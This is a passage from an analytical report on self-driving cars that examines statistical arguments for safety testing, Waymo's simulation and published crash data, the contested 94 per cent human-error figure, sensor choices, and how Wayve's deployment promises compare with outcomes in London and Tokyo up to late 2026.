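To be 95 per cent confident that the system is at least as safe as this, a tester needs a distance at which such luck would have a chance of only 5 per cent. Setting e^(−pn) = 0.05 gives

n = −ln(0.05) / p ≈ 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles,

which is the figure that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* also gives. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would need about twelve and a half years. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before cars go on sale.

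The calculation assumes that the system stays the same, but developers constantly change their software. It also assumes that the tester knows nothing about the car beforehand. A safety researcher objected to this second assumption in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, arguing that no company would put a car on the road without good reason to think it safe. The researcher would instead judge the miles by how much they add to the confidence people already have.

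As a simplified example, suppose a new system is either ten times safer than human drivers or twice as dangerous, and it completes 100 million miles without a death. Someone who was 90 per cent confident that it was the safer kind should now be about 99 per cent confident, while someone who started at 10 per cent should have reached only about 47 per cent. Their confidence still differs widely after the same evidence, so tests done before deployment still matter a great deal.

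### Scenarios and simulation

In 2019, Kendall proposed "mean scenario success" for such tests. He plotted performance against how often each scenario occurs, and argued that developers should consider how complex the driving is, not only how often a human intervenes. If a car handles all of 990 easy encounters but fails five of ten hard ones, its overall success rate is 99.5 per cent. Weighting the two types of scenario equally lowers the score to 75 per cent, which makes the weakness obvious.

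But somebody has to choose the scenarios. Kendall argued against hand-written rules because nobody can list every edge case, and the same limit applies to a list of tests. A high score shows that the car copes with the situations its testers thought of or found in their recordings.

Simulation lets developers run far more of these tests, including crashes they could never stage. Waymo distinguishes closed-loop simulation, in which other road users react to the car, from replaying a recording, in which they don't. In a replay, a driver who cut in front of the car still does so even if the car brakes early. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of a human driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver.

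These results depend on the simulator being realistic. Kendall told Sequoia's hosts that he agrees with a common saying in the field that anyone with a perfect simulator has solved self-driving, and vice versa. This implies that nobody has a perfect simulator yet. Waymo's evaluation system, called the Critic, is meant to stop the driving model from "grading its own homework". But Waymo builds the driver, the simulator and the Critic from the same foundation model, so a blind spot in one could appear in all three.

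Waymo also argues that no amount of simulation, or of driving with a test driver, can replace experience of fully autonomous driving. This argument favors Waymo, which has more of that experience than its competitors, but it is still a serious one for Wayve, because when a test driver takes over early, nobody finds out what the car would have done next.

### Published crash records

Waymo has published far more safety data than Wayve. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The table compares their crash rate per million miles with that of human drivers in the same areas, counting all crashes regardless of who was at fault.

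| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The first row works out to about three serious crashes for Waymo, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo adjusts the human figures towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate to allow for crashes that people don't report to the police. The comparison excludes freeways, includes little or no driving in snow, and doesn't adjust for the time of day.

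The total is also very close to the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but Waymo can't claim to have passed this test. The threshold applies only if nobody has died, and Waymo doesn't publish a separate result for deaths because it hasn't yet driven enough miles for one to be statistically significant.

Other analyses had similar results. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of roughly 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) treats Austin as an exception, although Waymo's own figures for the city show 84 per cent fewer injury crashes. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied insurance claims over 25 million miles and found 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for human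 drivers overall. It found 90 per cent fewer than for people driving recent cars, so the age of the vehicles probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

This record is evidence against the idea that hybrids give the worst of both worlds, at least on safety, but it doesn't show which part of Waymo's system is responsible. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand, so their results can't substitute for those of a system designed to work without such maps.

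Wayve does not appear to have published crash rates of this kind. It gave no intervention figures for its 90-city tour, and its London service, launched with human supervisors in September 2026, is too new to show much about serious crashes. Even a good record there would reflect the combined performance of the software and the supervisors.

### Human error

Kendall often cites the share of accidents that people cause to explain the potential of self-driving cars. He told Sequoia's hosts that the share was "95 percent or above", while acknowledging that statistics differ. In an undated interview with SoftBank, a Wayve investor, he said that human error accounted for over 99.6 per cent of road accidents, which kill 1.3 million people a year.

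The usual source for figures of this size is a study by NHTSA, the American road-safety agency. *Statistically Significant*, a history of the number by the law firm Nelson Law, quotes the original result. Investigators assigned the "critical reason" for a crash to the driver in 94 per cent of cases, with a margin of 2.2 points. They assigned about 2 per cent each to vehicle faults and to the environment, such as slippery roads. NHTSA defined the critical reason as the last event in the chain leading to the crash, and warned readers not to interpret it as the cause.

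For example, if a driver pulls out of a junction where a hedge hides the traffic and hits a cyclist, the critical reason may be that the driver failed to see the cyclist, but cutting the hedge or redesigning the junction could have prevented the crash. A self-driving car might not see past the hedge either. Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, called the 94 per cent figure misleading and wanted the government to stop using it, as Automotive Fleet's *Nation’s Top Safety Investigator Calls Out DOT for Misleading Crash Stat* (2022) reported.

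NHTSA attributed about 41 per cent of the crashes to failures of recognition, such as not noticing a hazard, and 33 per cent to bad decisions. A self-driving system can't be distracted by a phone, so it should avoid many of the recognition failures. It will avoid the bad decisions only if it makes better ones than human drivers do, which its developers have to demonstrate, and it can also make mistakes that no human would.

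Kendall went further in the Sequoia interview, saying that a car with the right sensors "can eliminate all accidents". Waymo's cars have such sensors, but the company's figures still imply about 180 injury crashes. Of these, 88 were front-to-rear collisions. That is 48 per cent fewer than human drivers would have had, compared with a 96 per cent reduction at intersections. Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault, but even a car that drives carefully can't always avoid being hit from behind by a human driver.

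The argument also does not transfer easily to driver assistance, Wayve's first consumer product, which still depends on a human driver but gives the driver less to do. The NTSB found in 2026 that overreliance on automation contributed to two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system. It called for better driver monitoring and stronger federal standards for partial automation.

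### Cameras, radar and lidar

Kendall also used the human-error figure in his argument about sensors. If inattention causes many crashes, an attentive car with only cameras could avoid them, and he thinks cameras alone can reach human level. He said that preventing some of the remaining accidents requires perception beyond vision, for example from radar and lidar, which also add redundancy. He therefore considers cameras alone suitable for driver assistance, but for eyes-off and driverless cars he prefers cameras and radar all around the car, with a lidar at the front.

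His emphasis here has changed since 2019, when he listed "low vehicle compute and sensor requirements" among the advantages of learned driving. His current emphasis also separates him from Tesla, whose cars rely on cameras alone.

On driverless cars, Kendall is closer to Waymo, which says that cameras "aren't enough". Waymo uses lidar for precise shape and distance, cameras for signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar for speed and for seeing through heavy rain, fog or dust. It also uses its HD maps as an input that helps when visibility is poor. Waymo says that its 200 million miles make the need for several sensors "clear", but its cars drove those miles with all three types, so there is no camera-only group to compare them with. Wayve is better placed to make that comparison, because it uses the same base model in camera-only cars and in cars with radar and lidar, but Kendall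 gave Sequoia's hosts no safety figures for either kind of car.

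## When driverless cars will arrive: forecasts and events

In his interview with Sequoia Capital, Kendall described eyes-off cars, driverless taxis and general-purpose robots but gave no year for any of them. Most of the dates come from announcements by Wayve and its partners, and they refer to different things. Companies use "autonomous" for test drives, supervised rides and driverless services.

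### The hundred-city aim

In 2022, after Wayve had raised $200 million, the University of Cambridge's *Alumni stories* reported that the company aimed to be the first to deploy autonomy in 100 cities, but the target had no year. Kendall repeats the aim in his biography. Wayve also planned to build a "Level 4+" prototype for cars and delivery vans, and to run delivery pilots with its partners' fleets. Kendall said in the profile, "We've solved the fundamental technical challenges".

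Deliveries came first, with a grocery trial that Wayve and the supermarket chain Asda announced in April 2023. But each vehicle carried a Wayve safety driver as well as an Asda employee, according to the Greater London Authority.

Wayve has since test-driven in over 500 cities, but it has not met the target if deployment has its ordinary meaning of a service that people can use. In early December 2026, London is the only city where the public can book a ride in a Wayve car, and a human sits at the wheel. Kendall's remark about the technical challenges was also premature. Three years later, he told Sequoia's hosts that there were "loads" of unusual situations that were still hard for his cars.

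### Assistance first

Kendall told the same hosts that Wayve had tried several ways of getting to market and that carmakers had won him over only in the last couple of years. Under the current plan, a carmaker builds cars with suitable cameras, radar and computing power, and licenses Wayve's software to run on them. The first version assists a human driver. A later version would let the driver look away, and the carmaker could then "take liability for the drive". Driverless taxis would use the same family of software on factory-fitted hardware.

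The attraction is the size of the market. Wayve's president, Erez Dagan, says the company is talking to 16 carmakers, according to SoftBank Vision Fund's *Reimagining the road to self-driving cars*. These are essentially all the major carmakers outside China. The profile, published by a Wayve investor, puts the licence fee at thousands of dollars per car. If 1 per cent of the 90 million cars built each year carried the software at $2,000 each, Wayve would earn $1.8 billion a year without needing approval for driverless operation.

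Those cars could also supply driving data from far more places than a test fleet can visit, if carmakers and owners agree to share it. Costs should also fall, because a carmaker buys sensors in bulk and gets the whole vehicle approved for sale, whereas many robotaxi developers add expensive equipment to finished cars. Kendall expects this approach to lead to "tens and hundreds of thousands of robo-taxis" at an affordable price. Wayve's London cars, Ford Mustangs with sensors on the roof, do not yet use it.

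The main objection is that a good assistance system may be a long way from working without a human driver. Suppose a car needs someone to step in once every 5,000 miles. An owner who drives 10,000 miles a year would have to step in twice a year, and might consider the system superb. A fleet of 1,000 driverless taxis, each covering 200 miles a day, would need someone to step in 40 times a day, with nobody at the wheel to do it.

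If the computer in an assisted car fails, the driver can steer and brake. A driverless car needs backup hardware to stop safely, and a carmaker can't add that with a software update. Wayve's plan therefore also depends on carmakers paying for equipment that the assistance product may not need.

Mercedes-Benz's planned Wayve system will only assist drivers, in cities and on motorways. As Popa points out, Mercedes already sells a separate eyes-off system, Drive Pilot. It lets drivers look away from the road, but only at up to 95 km/h in the right-hand lane of a motorway, behind another vehicle, when the temperature is above 4 °C. Drivers will be able to use the Wayve system in many more places, but they will have to keep watching the road.

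Nissan has also chosen driver assistance for its planned van, the Elgrand, with a 2027 start, according to SoftBank Vision Fund. Stellantis, the maker of Jeep, has gone straight to robotaxis. Wayve said in June 2026 that it would put its system in Stellantis vehicles on Uber's network.

### London and the British rules

In June 2025, Wayve and Uber announced plans for a fully driverless service in London, EVMagz reported. The government had just brought forward the start of commercial pilots by more than a year, to spring 2026, but that spring passed without a launch.

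Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year*, reports that the supervised service that followed in September started with 12 vehicles, on an app with 45,000 other licensed drivers. Transport for London approved up to 15 vehicles for one year, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*. Passengers pay no extra and can switch to an ordinary car before the Wayve arrives. They can travel anywhere in London except to or from its airports. The Next Web's *Uber opens a London waitlist for Wayve robotaxis* reports that Uber owns and operates the fleet, while Wayve supplies the software.

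*Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) describes two legal routes for such a service in Britain. Wayve and Uber took the older one, in which TfL licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, like minicabs. A licensed driver must therefore sit in the driver's seat and remains legally responsible even while the software drives.

The newer route opened on 15 May 2026, when part of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 came into force. It works as follows:

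1. A company applies to the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, a national body, for an Automated Passenger Services permit.
2. It has to satisfy requirements on matters such as passenger protection, accessibility and how it will manage incidents.
3. For a taxi-like service in London, TfL must consent before the agency can issue the permit.

The permit can cover trials with or without a safety driver. By early September, no operator in London had completed the first stage of the process, and none appears to have obtained one by early December. The government plans to bring the rest of the Act into force in the second half of 2027. Fortune (2025) reported that a larger rollout would have to wait until then.

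Popa calls the reason for the driver "legal rather than technical". That is true of the licence, but it doesn't show that Wayve's software was ready to drive alone. Fortune reported that, as of October 2025, Britain had not allowed Wayve to test on public roads without safety drivers or remote supervision. Anonymous sources told the Financial Times that TfL was holding up the launches by not producing guidelines. Kersley, who spoke to people inside TfL and the companies, also blames infighting at TfL, the limits of the technology and a political struggle at City Hall.

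TfL has promised guidance on when it will consent but had given no timetable by October, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). The committee was unconvinced that safety results from American cities would carry over to London's streets. It also heard evidence of cars hesitating, making unexpected manoeuvres and dealing badly with emergency services. None of the vehicles on trial could take a wheelchair. The committee wants the government to hand the permit power to TfL. Wright supports this proposal in *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout* (2026).

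Public opinion may not push TfL to move faster. Nordqvist cites a YouGov survey of 1,053 London adults in June 2026, in which 42 per cent opposed autonomous passenger vehicles and 29 per cent supported them. On 3 December the London Assembly called on the Mayor and TfL to study a model led by public transport instead (*Research required on other uses for autonomous vehicle technology*, 2026).

Waymo faces the same rules. In January its head of policy for the UK and Europe confirmed a target of driverless rides in London by the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Independent's *Waymo reveals date for London driverless taxi launch*. In October the Transport Committee wrote that no fully autonomous passenger service had yet launched in Europe. Waymo already runs driverless taxis in America, so a company's lack of a London permit is weak evidence that its cars can't drive themselves.

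### Tokyo

Wayve, Nissan and Uber plan a robotaxi pilot in Tokyo from late 2026, subject to talks with the authorities. The prototype is an electric Nissan LEAF designed for Level 4. According to Wayve (2026), it has two NVIDIA processors, cameras and radar around the car, and a lidar at the front. Nissan is developing the redundant vehicle systems that a driverless taxi needs, so this car is a better test of the factory-fitted plan than the London Mustangs are.

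In August, Holloway (2026) reported in *Uber taps Hinomaru Kotsu to run Tokyo robotaxi pilot fleet* that Hinomaru Kotsu would run the pilot's depots and charging. In September, the launch was still due by the end of the year, according to News On Japan's *Tokyo Plans Self-Driving Ride Trial This Year* (2026). The pilot does not appear to have begun by early December. Even if it starts on time, it will probably be supervised, since Wayve describes progressing from pilots with safety operators to larger services.

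Wayve will have competition in Japan as well. The news site Nippon.com reported on 30 October that Waymo and Toyota would start running driverless taxis there (*Toyota, Waymo to Start Driverless Taxi Operations in Japan*, 2026).

### Promises and outcomes

The table compares the main plans with what had happened by early December 2026. Kendall stated some of the plans himself, and Wayve or its partners announced the others.

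| Date | Source | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | University of Cambridge; Kendall's biography | First to deploy autonomy in 100 cities; no year | Supervised public rides in one city |
| 2022 | University of Cambridge | Level 4+ prototype and delivery pilots; no year | Delivery trial in 2023 with a safety driver; Level 4 prototype with Nissan shown in 2026 |
| June 2025 | Wayve and Uber | Driverless service in London; government allows pilots from spring 2026 | Supervised rides from September 2026; no driverless service |
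| February 2026 | Ontario Teachers’ Pension Plan | Consumers ride in Wayve robotaxis in commercial trials from 2026 | Met in London, with a driver in each car |
| March 2026 | Wayve | Tokyo pilot from late 2026 | No sign of a start yet |
| March 2026 | Wayve | Robotaxi trials with Uber in more than 10 cities; no year | One city |
| June 2026 | Wayve | Robotaxis from Stellantis on Uber | No launch yet |
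| July 2026 | Nissan's plan, in Claims Journal | Driver assistance in the Elgrand by March 2028 | Not yet due |
| September 2026 | Wayve and Mercedes-Benz | Driver assistance in production cars within two years | Not yet due |

Kendall's more ambitious forecasts have no deadline, so no delay could prove them wrong. In April 2026, on Gradient Dissent's *Uber, Nissan, and Mercedes Chose This Self-Driving Startup*, he said that driverless capability in every vehicle was "clearly the steady state of where we're going". He also predicted hundreds of thousands of robotaxis without saying when.

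He also told Sequoia's hosts he was "sure" that scaling up Wayve's current approach would produce Level 5 driving "at the limit". But he added that the unlimited training data that this would require was neither economically nor technically feasible. When they asked about the next five to fifteen years, he imagined cars communicating so well that cities could do without traffic lights, though he said this was speculation.

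### Waymo and the wait for everywhere

Waymo took the opposite route from Wayve, starting with driverless taxis in a few places and adding cities. Fortune counted five American cities with commercial service in October 2025, and by July 2026 there were about a dozen. In April Waymo reported more than 4 million driverless miles a week.

Kendall contrasts his plan with what he calls "city-by-city robo-taxis". Gradient Dissent summarises his argument as a choice between 100 million cars a year and 10,000 robotaxis, with the cars as the far bigger bet. Cars may be the bigger market, but the comparison flatters Wayve because it sets roughly the entire car industry's annual output against a fleet with nobody driving. Waymo's recent growth also suggests that adding cities one at a time need not be as slow as Kendall implies.

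Tesla is a closer precedent for selling driver assistance first. Its few Cybercabs in Austin show that this approach can lead to driverless operation, but The Information noted that they arrived only after a decade of talk.

Phil Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon specialist, told Reuters that safe driverless deployment across the United States would take at least another decade and would "most likely demand new innovations". Waymo's success in a dozen cities is consistent with this forecast, because covering the country also means rural roads, snow and places where a taxi fleet would lose money. Kendall gives no date, so he and Koopman don't directly contradict each other. If Waymo keeps adding cities at its recent pace, many Americans could have access to a driverless taxi well before Koopman's decade is over, though a car that can drive itself anywhere is much further off.

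### After cars, robots

Kendall wants Wayve's software to control other machines eventually. He told Sequoia's hosts that robots would master mobility long before manipulation, or handling objects, which he said was perhaps "at the maturity of where self driving was in 2015". He said manipulation data is harder to obtain, the global supply chain for the hardware is less developed, and engineers still find it hard to give robots a sense of touch.

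Kendall spoke in 2025, so the comparison puts manipulation about ten years behind driving. It also implies that the most confident predictions may come early. SoftBank Vision Fund quotes him calling 2017 "the peak hype cycle" for autonomous cars, when "everyone thought it was a year away". On the same timetable, hype about robot hands would peak around 2027, and robots would reach roughly Waymo's present position in about 2036. Kendall didn't work out those dates, and he may expect faster progress because he thinks a model trained on cars and other machines will become more general and help with new tasks.
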